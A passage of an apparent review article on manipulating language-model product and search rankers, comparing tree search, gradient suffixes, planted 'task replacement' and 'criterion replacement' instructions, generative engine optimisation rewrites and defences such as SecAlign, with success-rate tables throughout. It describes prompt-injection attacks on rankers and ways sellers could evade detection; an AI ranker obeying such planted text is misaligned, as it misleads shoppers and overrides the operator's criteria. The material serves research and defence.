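The cost of these searches is unlikely to stop a seller. Pfrommer and colleagues report model costs of about $515, mostly for OpenAI's models. That total covered 200 searches, one for each of 50 products on four models, as well as other experiments, so a search cost at most about $2.60 on average. They kept the searches short to save money and point out that a company promoting a few pages could afford much longer ones.

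If a service limited users to 100 queries a day, a full tree search would take two days, and 256,000 tests would take seven years. A run of nearly identical requests may also attract attention, and Liu and colleagues present their low query count partly as a way to avoid detection.

A harder limit is that a seller usually can't submit a list to a shop's ranker. They have to change the live product page, wait for the shop to index it and then search as a customer would. If indexing takes a day, testing 72 texts in sequence takes more than ten weeks, and the competing products may change in the meantime. The seller can avoid the wait by sending lists to the same commercial model through its developer interface, as the researchers did. But these tests use the seller's own prompt, and the finished text still has to work with the shop's prompt.

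### Random answers and lucky texts

Generative rankers add noise to every test. If the target's place among eight products varies completely at random, its standard deviation is 2.3 places. If two texts vary this much and one places a full position better on average, the worse one still comes out ahead about a third of the time when the ranker gives two answers for each. The search then keeps the wrong text, and the writer learns from a misleading comparison.

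Testing many texts also makes it likely that one of them succeeds by luck. To end the search by Pfrommer and colleagues, the target has to come first in one answer and at least second in the other. Suppose a useless text leaves the target with a 5% chance of first place and a 5% chance of second place in each answer. It passes with a probability of

0.05² + 2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0075

or 0.75%. Among 72 such texts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9925⁷² ≈ 42%. The attacker would then stop early and publish a text that does nothing.

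Ten answers per text would make this much less likely but raise the maximum from 144 queries to 720. Retesting only the apparent winner on ten new lists, and resuming the search if it fails, takes fewer queries.

The same precaution matters for published success rates. Pfrommer and colleagues plot the full spread of scores after the attack. Two answers couldn't provide that, so they evidently measured their gains with further runs. CORE's loop stops at the first answer that passes its threshold. If the reported success rates count that answer instead of a new one, they include texts that passed only by chance.

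## Experiments with fixed instructions planted in a document

Some of the texts that Pfrommer and colleagues found by tree search contained direct instructions to the ranker about what to list first. If such an instruction works without revision, an attacker can write it once, paste it into any item and skip the search. Placing a command to the model inside a document is a form of prompt injection. Experiments with fixed planted instructions are the strongest evidence against the claim that attacks on rankers need optimisation, because the attacker uses neither the ranker's weights nor its answers.

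### Replacing the task or redefining relevance

Qian and colleagues wrote two such texts. Both contain a marker, a distinctive string that the instructions can refer to, so the same text can be used unchanged in any document and for any query.

- Task replacement, which they call Decision Objective Hijacking, tells the model to stop judging relevance and report which passage contains the marker.
- Criterion replacement, which they call Decision Criteria Hijacking, keeps the ranking task but redefines relevance, so that the passage with the marker counts as the most relevant.

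Task replacement is the attack that Qian and colleagues call grey-box. The version they print tells the model to choose between two labels, so it suits a pairwise ranker that uses the same labels, but a listwise ranker would give a useless answer. They consider criterion replacement, which leaves the answer format unchanged, the more practical threat.

Both attacks work only if the model stops applying the operator's criteria when a passage contradicts them. Finding effective wording may take trial and error, but anyone who copies the finished text avoids that work.

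### Success rates in pairs and sets of four

Yin and colleagues repeated these experiments and extended them to more models. They ran 4,096 trials for each combination of model, ranking scheme, instruction and dataset. In each trial, they first ran the ranker on a set of unaltered passages. They then planted the instruction in a passage that had not come first and ran the ranker on the set again. Each set had two passages in pairwise trials and four in setwise and listwise trials.

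The table gives the attack success rate for web search queries from the 2019 TREC Deep Learning benchmark, with the instruction at the end of the passage. It omits task replacement in lists, where the original text was faulty.

| Ranker | Pairs, task | Pairs, criterion | Sets, task | Sets, criterion | Lists, criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.6% | 3.3% | 73.0% | 70.6% | 18.1% |
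| Qwen3-8B | 95.7% | 8.0% | 87.2% | 83.8% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.0% | 98.2% | 88.9% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.9% | 95.4% | 90.0% | 96.3% | 97.2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 95.5% | 91.6% | 94.3% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 99.1% | 71.0% | 94.9% | 90.5% | 99.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 98.95% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 99.98% | 99.81% |

One unrevised text succeeded almost every time on GPT-4.1-mini, a proprietary model, under every scheme in the table. The experiments didn't compare the planted instructions with neutral text of the same length, but chance gives a rough baseline. If the instruction merely confused the ranker into choosing at random, the target would come first in 50% of pairs and 25% of sets of four. Confusion can't explain rates above 95%, but it could explain the 18.1% for Qwen3-1.7B in lists, so that result isn't evidence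 that the model followed the instruction.

In the original listwise version of task replacement, an error in the text caused models to give unusable answers. An attacker who never sees the ranker's answers would not notice such an error. Yin and colleagues corrected the text after consulting Qian and colleagues, and success rates then ranged from 22% to 93% on the 2019 queries. They excluded this setting from further analysis because the corrected text no longer matched the text used for the other schemes. The original listwise results for Gemma-3-27B were also based on only 256 and 293 usable answers, whereas the repeat obtained more than 3,800 for each instruction.

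Most of the other results were similar in both studies. In pairs and sets, the two studies differed by less than six percentage points on average. The exceptions were mainly small models. On Qwen3-8B, the success rate of criterion replacement fell from 26.8% to 8.0% in pairs and rose from 61.7% to 83.8% in sets. Yin and colleagues suspect that subtle differences in the computing environment caused these discrepancies. An attacker can't control such details, so a fixed text is less dependable against these models than a single success rate suggests.

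### Model size and architecture

Both papers conclude that larger and more capable models are generally more vulnerable. Task replacement in pairs followed this pattern in the Gemma-3 family, where its success rate rose from 15.6% at 1 billion parameters to 61.2% at 4 billion, 95.5% at 12 billion and 99.1% at 27 billion. But criterion replacement succeeded less often against the 27-billion-parameter model than against the 12-billion one. In the Qwen3 family, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, followed the task-replacement text in 99.9% of pairs, more often than any larger version.

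A plausible explanation is that a model has to understand an instruction to follow it. Even many small models can easily spot a marker, but applying a new definition of relevance is harder. A low success rate on a weak model may therefore mean that the model can't follow the planted instruction, not that it can resist attacks. Gemma-3-1B, for example, was hard to manipulate, but it ranked passages far worse than BM25 even without an attack.

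Flan-T5 is a more interesting exception because it ranks well. The attacks succeeded on the two Flan-T5 models in only about 3% of trials on average across pairs and sets. Flan-T5 has an encoder-decoder architecture, in which one part of the model reads the whole input and another writes the answer. In the part that reads, each token can draw on the tokens both before and after it, whereas the other models in the study are decoder-only, so each token can draw only on earlier ones.

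Yin and colleagues credit the architecture, and suggest that reading in both directions makes the model give less weight to instructions near the end of the prompt. They also suggest that Flan-T5's early training on filling in missing stretches of text may help it notice text that doesn't belong. However, the comparison doesn't separate the effects of architecture and training. Flan-T5 also failed to produce a valid ranked list, even without an attack. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the prompt template, but it may mean that the model follows a narrower range of instructions, which would make it less likely to follow planted ones too. The two versions tested have only 0.8 and 3 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether a large encoder-decoder model would resist equally well.

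Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, showed no such resistance. Attacks on it had an average success rate of 84.8%, compared with 83.6% for the ordinary Qwen3-32B.

### Placement, length and the operator's prompt

The position of the instruction within the document can affect whether the attack succeeds. Qian and colleagues concluded that it makes no difference, but their own results include a clear exception, which Yin and colleagues confirmed. On Qwen3-32B, criterion replacement succeeded in about 95% of pairs when the instruction was at the end of a passage but only 58% when it was at the start. In sets of four, the end had a more general advantage, often of 10 to 20 percentage points. The attacker chooses the placement, so this is a small obstacle unless the operator cuts off the end of long documents.

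Document length may matter more. Yin and colleagues found the highest success rates on DBpedia, whose encyclopedia entries average 50 words. Rates were lower on medical abstracts, which average 161 words, and lower still on Touché-2020, whose arguments average 292. They suggest that a long document dilutes the instruction. But SciFact had lower rates than Touché-2020 even though its documents are shorter, at 214 words on average, possibly because its relevance labels have only two levels. Nobody varied the length of the same documents, so the effect of length alone is uncertain.

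A small test by Qian and colleagues used whole web pages, which are usually much longer. They took Google's top ten results for each of ten queries, had a model rank them by pairwise comparison, and planted an instruction in the page that came last. The instruction seems to be the attack later called criterion replacement. They repeated the test with eleven wordings of the operator's ranking prompt, so this is one of the few tests of whether a fixed text works across prompts.

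Averaged over the eleven wordings, the attacked page rose 3.5 places on Llama-3-8B and 1.5 places on Llama-3-70B, out of a possible nine. Depending on the wording, the average rise ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 places on the smaller model and from 0.75 to 2.25 on the larger one. A page that won nearly all its comparisons would have climbed close to nine places, so the instruction was far less effective here than on short passages. Some of the rise may not be due to the attack, because a page in last place can only rise and the paper gives no results for a rerun without the attack. The larger model was more resistant, contrary to the paper's main conclusion.

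### Re-ranking a hundred passages

Yin and colleagues had language models rerank the top 100 passages from BM25, using setwise picks, because success in a set of four doesn't show how much a full list of results would suffer. They planted an instruction in every candidate that human assessors had judged irrelevant and left the relevant ones unchanged. Each of the four attacks placed one of the two instructions at either the start or the end of the passage. The table gives nDCG@10, the 0-to-1 measure of list quality, for the most and least harmful attacks.

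| Ranker | No attack | Most harmful attack | Least harmful attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.729 | 0.074 | 0.297 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.720 | 0.090 | 0.269 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.737 | 0.096 | 0.211 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.152 | 0.376 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.695 | 0.134 | 0.517 |
| Flan-T5-XL | 0.695 | 0.691 | 0.714 |

BM25 alone scored 0.506, so under most of the attacks users would have been better off without the language model. Flan-T5-XL was almost unaffected. For 14 of the 15 models, placing the instruction at the end of the document did significantly more damage than placing it at the start.

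This test measures the harm to users when an attacker controls every irrelevant document, which no single seller could do. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions are unlikely in practice. The result also can't show how much any one attacked item gains, because dozens of candidates carry the same text and compete for the top places.

The success rates in sets of four can be used to roughly estimate one seller's chance of ranking first. The sorting procedure arranges the passages in a tree, with up to three below each one, so a passage at the bottom of a tree of 100 has to win four picks to come first. With task replacement, the chance of winning all four would be 0.998⁴ ≈ 99% on Llama-3.3-70B and 0.872⁴ ≈ 58% on Qwen3-8B. This estimate assumes that the picks are independent and that the original trials represent ordinary candidates. It suggests that a single planted instruction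 could take a passage to the top on a vulnerable ranker, if the passage reaches the ranker.

### One altered product in a full pipeline

A planted instruction can fail because it makes the document harder to retrieve. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real Amazon product listings. For each query, a retriever passed ten products to Qwen3-8B, which ranked them. The top five then went back to the same model, which recommended three. The researchers added a criterion-replacement instruction to the end of the listing that the ranker had originally put tenth.

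They first kept the ten candidates fixed, as most earlier studies had done. They then put the altered listing back into the shop's index and ran the whole process again. The table averages the results for BM25 and a dense retriever, each tested on 200 queries.

| Stage reached by the altered product | Candidates fixed | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Ten candidates | 100% | 59% |
| Top five after ranking | 69% | 21% |
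| Three recommendations | 44% | 15% |

With fixed candidates, the attack raised the product from tenth to an average rank of 3.8, the largest gain of the seven attacks in the study. In the full pipeline, about 41% of the altered listings no longer reached the ranker. Yin and colleagues explain that the added text dilutes the words and meaning that match the query. Only a third of the listings that did reach the ranker made the top five, so retrieval accounts for only part of the attack's weaker performance in the full pipeline.

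Pfrommer and colleagues had found that their insertions barely changed how a retriever represents a page. Both results may be right, because an instruction makes up a larger share of a short product listing than of a web page. The pipeline also passed only ten products to the ranker, so a small drop in the retrieval score could exclude one near the cut-off. A system that passes on 100 would probably lose fewer. The ranker, Qwen3-8B, had been among the models less susceptible to this instruction in lists. A more susceptible ranker could raise the final 15%, but not above the 59% that survived retrieval.

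Both instructions also openly address an assistant and have nothing to do with the product, so a human reader would notice them. In the same study, an off-the-shelf filter caught most of the altered listings.

### Tests on models from 2026

The rankers in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)* (Caville, Kayser and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models recommended restaurants, hotels or tours based on saved web pages. The researchers altered one page to promote a chosen business, and compared instructions to the model with plain claims, such as a statement that the business ranks first in its city.

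Another language model revised each text up to 20 times, using the ranker's answers as feedback, so the texts were not fixed. Even so, instructions in the visible text put the business first in only 2 of 12 trials, compared with 10 of 12 for claims. Without any alteration, the business never came first in 160 runs. The normalised rank gain from instructions, based on the best attempt, was 0.375 on Haiku 4.5 and 0.042 on Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 sometimes identified the text as an embedded instruction and named the page it came from.

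These numbers suggest that overt instructions have become much less effective on at least one recent model. But each model had only six such trials, and all the models came from one company. Caville and colleagues also had Sonnet 5 write the instructions, and it may not have written the most effective ones. They didn't test the two texts by Qian and colleagues.

*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with models from more companies, though it did not test ranking. Fixed questions were planted in documents that models had to translate, edit or search for names. Some of the questions came with phrases that claimed authority over earlier instructions. A model failed if it answered the planted question. Claude Opus 4.6 failed in 14.8% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash in 36.6% and GPT-5.4 Mini in 38.4%. Letting models reason before responding reduced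 the failure rate by an average of 6 to 13 percentage points, depending on the amount of reasoning.

Model size had no consistent effect here either. Within the Claude family, the larger models resisted planted questions better, but Llama 3.3 70B did slightly worse than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that vulnerability depends more on how a developer trains a model than on its size.

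The rates from this experiment don't carry over directly to ranking. Llama 3.3 70B answered 52.2% of the planted questions but followed the two ranking instructions in nearly every pair and set. A model that usually ignores a stray question in a translation may still follow planted text written for a ranking task. The results show that several recent models still follow some planted text even when the attacker hasn't searched for effective wording.

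### Separating data from instructions

An operator can put marks around each item and state in the prompt that nothing between them is an instruction. This adds almost no overhead, and *PARSE* (2026), a study of defences for professional applications, describes it as effective against obvious injections. But the model still processes the marks, the warning and the planted instructions as one piece of text. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) therefore concludes that such measures "do not create a hard security boundary".

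*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) reports that marking off the applicant's text eliminated all successful attacks on a simulated CV screener. The simulation's rules make the screener follow only commands outside the marked area, so the defence could not fail, and the result is not evidence about real models.

A stronger approach is to fine-tune the model to follow only the operator's part of the prompt, as StruQ and SecAlign do. Both use special marks to separate the instructions from the data, and software deletes these marks from incoming documents so that an attacker can't forge them. SecAlign fine-tunes the model by rewarding answers that ignore planted instructions. A shop that rents a proprietary model usually can't retrain it this way and has to rely on the model's developer.

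Hermon and colleagues measured SecAlign's benefit and drawback with two scores, security and fidelity. Security is the share of cases in which the model didn't answer the planted question. Fidelity is the share in which it kept the planted text when the task required it, as in translation.

| Model | Security before | Security after | Fidelity before | Fidelity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.9% | 99.3% | 92.3% | 73.9% |
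| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.8% | 99.3% | 96.5% | 71.0% |

The training nearly eliminated the failures, but partly by making the models ignore text that looks like an instruction. A ranker doesn't have to reproduce the product descriptions, so ignoring such text may harm its output less than a translator's. However, care instructions and setup steps can help a shopper choose, so a ranker that ignores them could misjudge a product.

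The high security score may not hold against other planted texts, because Hermon and colleagues chose theirs in advance and didn't adapt them to the defence. *ObliInjection* (2025) presents an attack for prompts that combine text from several sources, as a ranker's prompt does. On a dataset of Amazon reviews, the attack succeeded in 63.8% of cases against a Llama-3-8B model trained with SecAlign.

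Even a perfect separation of data from instructions would stop only commands. A seller's claim that a blender is the quietest on the market would still get through, because it is product information that the ranker is supposed to consider. Claims of this kind worked better than instructions on the two newer Claude models. *PARSE* notes the same gap for marked-off text, where the marks do not flag planted text that resembles the rest of the document.

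## Experiments with rewriting that never consults the ranker

A seller can also make a product sound better without addressing the ranker. In the experiments below, a language model rewrites a description in a fixed style, such as with more statistics or in a more authoritative tone. In most of them, the model is never given the ranker's output.

### Visibility in a written answer

In *GEO*, Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) coined the term "generative engine optimisation". They had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer 1,000 test queries from the top five Google results, citing sources in every sentence. They then rewrote one randomly chosen page per query in nine styles and compared the answers.

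They measured a page's visibility in the answer, not its rank. The score adds up the words in the sentences that cite the page and gives later sentences less weight:

visibility = sum over citing sentences of (words in the sentence) × e^(−position / number of sentences)

When sources share a sentence, its words are divided among them. The scores are scaled to add up to 100, so an average page scores about 20.

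Suppose an answer has five sentences of 20 words each. A page cited only in the first sentence scores 20 × e^(−1/5) = 16.4 before scaling. A page cited in the third and fourth sentences scores 20 × (e^(−3/5) + e^(−4/5)) = 20.0, so it is more visible even though its citations come later.

Adding quotations worked best, raising the average score from 19.3 to 27.2. This 41% gain is the basis for the paper's claim of "up to 40%". Three years later, *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the same styles on newer models, using the same test queries and almost the same measure.

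| Style | GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2023 | gpt-oss-120b, 2026 | Llama-3.3-70B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 19.3 | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| Quotations | 27.2 | 22.0 | 22.6 |
| Statistics | 25.2 | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| Fluency | 24.7 | 21.9 | 21.4 |
| Citations | 24.6 | 21.7 | 21.4 |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Keywords from the query | 17.7 | 20.5 | 21.7 |

The gain from quotations fell to 10% on one model and 12% on the other. Newer models may respond less to these styles. But Sourirajan and colleagues also told their rewriter not to invent quotations, sources or unverifiable numbers, so some of the original gain may have come from invented material.

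Methods that learn from an engine's answers did better in the same test. One, from *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), extracts rules from the engine's past preferences and reached 27.2 on gpt-oss-120b. The method that Sourirajan and colleagues trained on engine feedback reached 32.6.

### C-SEO Bench: measuring rank instead

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tests whether rewriting a document makes a model cite it earlier. In one task, the model recommends retail products, video games or books. In the other, it answers questions from web pages, news articles or debate texts. The benchmark has more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents. GPT-4o-mini rewrote the documents, and GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered the queries.

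They added two methods to the earlier styles. "Content improvement" combines seven styles, and "LLM guidance" starts the text with a summary written for a language model. The table shows the average number of places gained on GPT-4o-mini. For comparison, the last column shows the effect of moving the unedited document to the top of the prompt.

| Domain | Statistics | Quotations | LLM guidance | Moved to top of prompt |
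|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 2.77 |
| Video games | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.89 |
| Books | −0.11 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 1.60 |
| Web questions | −0.53 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| News | −0.05 | −0.06 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| Debate | −0.80 | −0.19 | 0.15 | 1.54 |

Only three of the 60 rewriting results were statistically significant gains (the paper's text counts 54 results). LLM guidance produced two of them, for retail products and video games, and content improvement produced the third, a gain of 0.18 places for retail products. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method produced a significant gain, and all ten lowered the average rank of retail products.

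Some individual products moved more than the averages suggest. LLM guidance raised 26.2% of the retail products, lowered 12.8% and left 61.0% where they were. Improving the fluency of debate texts raised them by 0.32 places on average. With only 142 queries and large variation, this could be chance, but a non-significant result doesn't prove that a style has no effect.

Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional search engine optimisation, which aims to raise a page in the retriever's results, matters far more than rewriting. Position clearly has a large effect, but the last column shows the most that this optimisation could achieve, because it assumes that the seller always reaches the top of the retriever's list and that the operator keeps the retriever's order in the prompt. Moving a retail product to third place in the prompt gained only 0.67 places.

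### Why the studies disagree

Puerto and colleagues blame the measure, because a page can gain words in an answer without moving up, as the example above shows. They also argue that Aggarwal and colleagues' scores fall once position is counted, which would support the pessimistic result. This second argument is weak because the adjustment slightly lowers nearly all the scores, including those of unedited pages, and the gain from quotations only falls from 43% to 41%.

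The measure can't be the whole explanation either, because Nimase and colleagues measured rank and still found gains. On Llama-3.1-8B, six of the same ten methods had an NRG of 0.08 to 0.125, while the other four gained at most 0.02. On GPT-4o-mini, the four strongest methods gained 0.07 to 0.08, which is roughly half to three quarters of a place in lists of eight to ten.

The queries may account for part of the difference. Nimase and colleagues' queries name only a type of item, such as a blender, so most candidates fit about equally well and wording can determine which ranks higher. The retail queries in C-SEO Bench came from real Amazon searches, and the candidates included close and partial matches. Wording probably has less influence when one product clearly fits the request better than another.

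The gain also depends on which model does the rewriting. When Nimase and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with Qwen2.5-14B, the gain from LLM guidance on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.079 to 0.032. *E-GEO* (2025) reports a test of stronger rewriters on 2,000 shopping queries, in which each rewriter received a one-sentence request to improve a product's rank. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised products by an average of 0.56 and 0.57 places across five rankers, and Llama 4 Maverick raised them by 0.36. These gains are small, but the rewrite takes the seller only one request to a chatbot.

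### When competitors rewrite too

These experiments let one seller rewrite while the others do nothing. If rewriting works, competitors will copy it, and only one product can be ranked first.

In an invented example, a ranker gives five blenders, A to E, scores of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a rewrite adds 2.5 points to any blender's score. The sellers adopt the rewrite one after another, starting with the seller of E.

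| Sellers who rewrite | Resulting order | Average gain for those who rewrite | Average loss for the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | A, B, E, C, D | 2 places | 0.5 places |
| D, E | A, D, B, E, C | 1.5 places | 1 place |
| C, D, E | C, A, D, B, E | 1 place | 1.5 places |
| B, C, D, E | B, C, A, D, E | 0.5 places | 2 places |
| All five | A, B, C, D, E | 0 places | none left |

The rewrite always adds 2.5 points, but it helps a seller less as more rivals rewrite too. When A is the only seller who hasn't rewritten, it has fallen to third, and rewriting returns it to first. Each seller therefore has a reason to rewrite, but once all of them have done so, they are back in their original ranks.

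Puerto and colleagues found that, for their two strongest methods in retail and video games, the average gain shrank steadily as the share of sellers using the method rose from 10% to 100%, and ended near zero. The steady decline is the informative result, since the near-zero gain at 100% follows almost entirely from the fact that the places in a full ranking always add up to the same total.

Sourirajan and colleagues simulated sets of five competing pages in which rivals used a mixture of rewriting methods. On gpt-oss-120b, an unedited page's visibility was 20.0 when no rivals rewrote their pages, but averaged 18.0 across levels of competition ranging from no rivals rewriting to all four. When all four rewrote, a page rewritten in any single style was less visible than an unedited page was when no rivals rewrote.

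Aggarwal and colleagues had earlier rewritten all five sources at once and reported that this helps small websites. With added citations, the page that Google ranked fifth gained 115% in visibility, while the first-ranked page lost 30%. But percentages exaggerate the benefit. If two pages with scores of 10 and 30 swap scores, one gains 200% and the other loses 67%, although the total hasn't changed. The average change from adding citations, taken across the five ranks, is about +25%, but there can't be a real overall gain because the scores always add up to 100.

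### Rewrite-to-Rank: a rewriter trained on retrieval scores

Most of this research keeps the set of retrieved pages fixed, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out. An exception is *Rewrite-to-Rank* (2025), in which Ho, Singh and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to rewrite advertisements so that a retriever would rank them higher and Gemini 1.5 Pro would mention them more often.

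The finished model rewrites an advertisement in one call, but its training did use feedback. For each advertisement, the researchers took up to three related queries, retrieved the competing advertisements and calculated a loss with three equally weighted parts. The parts reward similarity to the query, greater similarity than three competitors, and similarity to the original text. Written out, with sim for the cosine similarity of two embeddings, the loss reduces to

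loss = −2 · sim(query, new text) − sim(original text, new text) + constant

The competitors appear only in the constant, so they don't affect which of two rewrites of the same advertisement scores better. The retriever also ranks by embedding similarity, so the training rewards a score very close to the retriever's own. The training doesn't use Gemini, so the method is a no-feedback attack on Gemini but not on the retriever.

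The gains in rank were tiny. The trained model raised MRR@5, the mean reciprocal rank within the top five, by 0.0073, which is equivalent to moving from second to first in one query out of 68. A prompted model without this training raised it by 0.0051. With a different prompt containing two examples, the untrained model raised it by 0.0067, while the trained one lowered it by 0.0008.

Gemini's answers changed more. Among queries for which the advertisement was in the top five both before and after the rewrite, Gemini mentioned it 2.8 percentage points more often with the trained model and 0.9 points more often with prompting alone. When the prompt included the two examples, both methods raised the rate by 1.9 points. Repeating the test with unedited advertisements changed the rate by up to 0.6 points, depending on how many results Gemini received. Most of the gains from rewriting are larger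 than this variation, but training on feedback had no consistent advantage over prompting a model once.

### Persuasion and manipulation

A seller rewriting a blender's description might add its measured noise level, which helps shoppers choose; repeat that it is ideal for anyone who needs a blender, which gives them no information; or invent a test that it won, which deceives them. If each version moves the blender from seventh to fifth in a list of ten, all three have the same NRG of 0.22.

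Whether the added information is true and relevant to what the user asked is a better test of an ethical rewrite than who edits the page or how the text reads. Puerto and colleagues call their methods ethical because owners edit only their own pages, but a seller who plants an instruction also edits only their own page. The wording isn't a sufficient test either, because in examples published by Nimase and colleagues, a text found by tree search and an authoritative rewrite both read like ordinary product copy.

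Some gains probably come from repetition. On the cross-encoder that Nimase and colleagues tested, LLM guidance had an NRG of 0.288, the highest of any method. Its summary restates the product type, which tells the shopper nothing new but, according to the paper, matches the query more closely.

Invented facts are harder to rule out. Aggarwal and colleagues list statistics among the styles that need no extra content, but a rewriter that replaces a vague statement with a number must either find that number or invent it. In one of their examples, the rewriter added an unsourced 70% increase in the use of robots, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%. Ho and colleagues' prompt has a similar problem. One of its two example rewrites turns affordable yoga pants into high-performance, breathable leggings, although the original advertisement mentions neither quality. Their loss rewards similarity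 to the original text, but a false claim about battery life, for example, would barely change the text's embedding.

Rewriting can also raise a page's visibility without adding anything. In Sourirajan and colleagues' test on gpt-oss-120b, conciseness was the most effective single style. It cut pages to about half their length and raised visibility from 20.0 to 23.4, while a language model's score for faithfulness to the original page fell only from 8.3 to 8.0. Adding quotations raised visibility less and lowered the score to 5.1, even though the prompt prohibited invented quotations. Sourirajan and colleagues caution that the score measures distance from the original page, not accuracy, so true additions can lower it as well as false ones.

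## Comparisons of access levels under one protocol

The studies described so far used different products, prompts and rankers, so their results don't show which kind of attack is strongest. GEO-BENCH, a benchmark by Nimase and colleagues, tests gradient attacks, tree search, one-call suffixes and rewriting styles on the same items with the same ranking prompt. It is separate from GEO-bench, a set of test queries by Aggarwal and colleagues. *Humanity's Last Choice* (2026), a proposal for a common evaluation standard, describes four benchmarks in this field and mentions gradient attacks only for GEO-BENCH.

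### Fifteen methods on the same 729 targets

The benchmark covers three gradient attacks (STS, RAF and StealthRank), tree search, a suffix that a language model writes in one call, and the ten rewriting styles from C-SEO Bench. Its 83 lists of items come from five datasets. Each item is the target once, while the others in its list keep their original text.

| Dataset | Lists | Items per list | Targets |
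|---|---|---|---|
| Ragroll (products from the study by Pfrommer and colleagues) | 50 | 7–8 | 399 |
| STSData (products) | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| RewriteToRank (products) | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| LLM Rank Optimizer (products) | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| C-SEO Bench (products, games, books, web, news, debate) | 6 | 10 | 60 |

Nimase and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the main ranker, along with Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B, GPT-4o-mini and a cross-encoder. They gave each ranker every list in ten shuffled orders, before and after the edit, and took the target's median rank. The main score is the normalised rank gain (NRG), averaged within each dataset and then across the five datasets with equal weight.

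The table gives the results on Llama-3.1-8B. The last column counts only targets that were below first place before the edit.

| Method | What it uses from the ranker | Mean NRG | Places gained in a list of ten | Targets moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS (30 targets) | weights | 0.013 | 0.1 | 0% |
| RAF | weights | 0.026 | 0.2 | 6% |
| StealthRank | weights | 0.031 | 0.3 | 10% |
| Suffix written in one call | nothing | 0.053 | 0.5 | 7% |
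| Best rewriting style | nothing | 0.125 | 1.1 | 22% |
| Tree search | returned order | 0.179 | 1.6 | 24% |

The best rewriting style, content improvement, used nothing from the ranker and gained four times as much as the best gradient attack. Tree search gained more still, but even it gained fewer than two places on average in a list of ten.

The released STS code produced valid suffixes only for STSData, so its score of 0.013 covers only 30 targets. Every method had little effect on these targets. Tree search gained 0.05, and no method gained more than 0.063. The STS score therefore isn't comparable with tree search's average of 0.179.

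Nimase and colleagues calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole lists, because targets in the same list share a query and rivals. Tree search beat the best rewriting style by 0.054 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.096), and the best rewriting style beat the one-call suffix by 0.072 (0.030 to 0.109). Both leads are clear, but the one-call suffix's lead over StealthRank is less certain, at 0.023 (0.000 to 0.045).

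StealthRank also moved more targets to first place than the one-call suffix, although its average gain was lower. This can happen when a method helps a few items a lot and harms others. For example, a suffix that lifts one product by five places and lowers four others by one place each has an average gain of only 0.2 places. A seller who can test the result and withdraw any text that lowers a product's rank might prefer this kind of method.

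### Measured search budgets

According to the search logs, tree search had the ranker write an average of 74 lists per target, while StealthRank ran for 2,000 iterations.

The comparison between 2,000 and 74 exaggerates the difference in computation, because the ranker has to generate each list token by token, while a gradient step doesn't generate one. Tree search also has to run the language model that writes the candidates. StealthRank took about 430 GPU hours in total and RAF about 400. Tree search took about 300, but Nimase and colleagues ran it twice, with a different model writing the candidates each time. Spread over 729 targets, that is about 35 minutes per target for StealthRank, 33 for RAF and 12 for one tree search. These figures are rough, since the totals may include extra runs, but they suggest that tree search needed about a third as much computation as the other methods,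 rather than the twenty-seventh implied by comparing 74 with 2,000.

Going from a single rewrite to tree search multiplied the work many times and raised the gain from 0.125 to 0.179.

The logs also show that more than a fifth of tree search's apparent wins were lucky results that failed a retest. With Llama-3.1-8B as the writer, the search reached first place in both of its test orders for 61% of targets, but only 78% of those targets had a median rank of first over ten new orders. With Qwen2.5-14B as the writer, the shares were 51% and 77%.

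### Why access to the weights did not win

The benchmark tests every text with the same prompt, an instruction to rank all the items in a numbered list. Tree search scored its candidates with this prompt, but the gradient attacks used others. RAF's search, for instance, prompts the model to begin a JSON list, so its suffixes make the target's name more likely at the start of that list. The benchmark tests whether those suffixes also raise the target in a numbered list.

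The gradient attacks had access to the model's weights but not to the prompt used to evaluate them. Tree search had no access to the weights, but every answer it received reflected that prompt.

Xing and colleagues found evidence that the prompt may matter more than the weights. They optimised RAF suffixes for ten cameras on Llama-3.1-8B, then tested the suffixes on other models. The best rank is 1, and they expect an average of 5.5 without an attack.

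| Ranker | RAF | StealthRank |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used for the search) | 3.37 | 5.20 |
| Vicuna-7B | 3.32 | 5.26 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.49 | 5.78 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3.92 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.76 | 5.95 |

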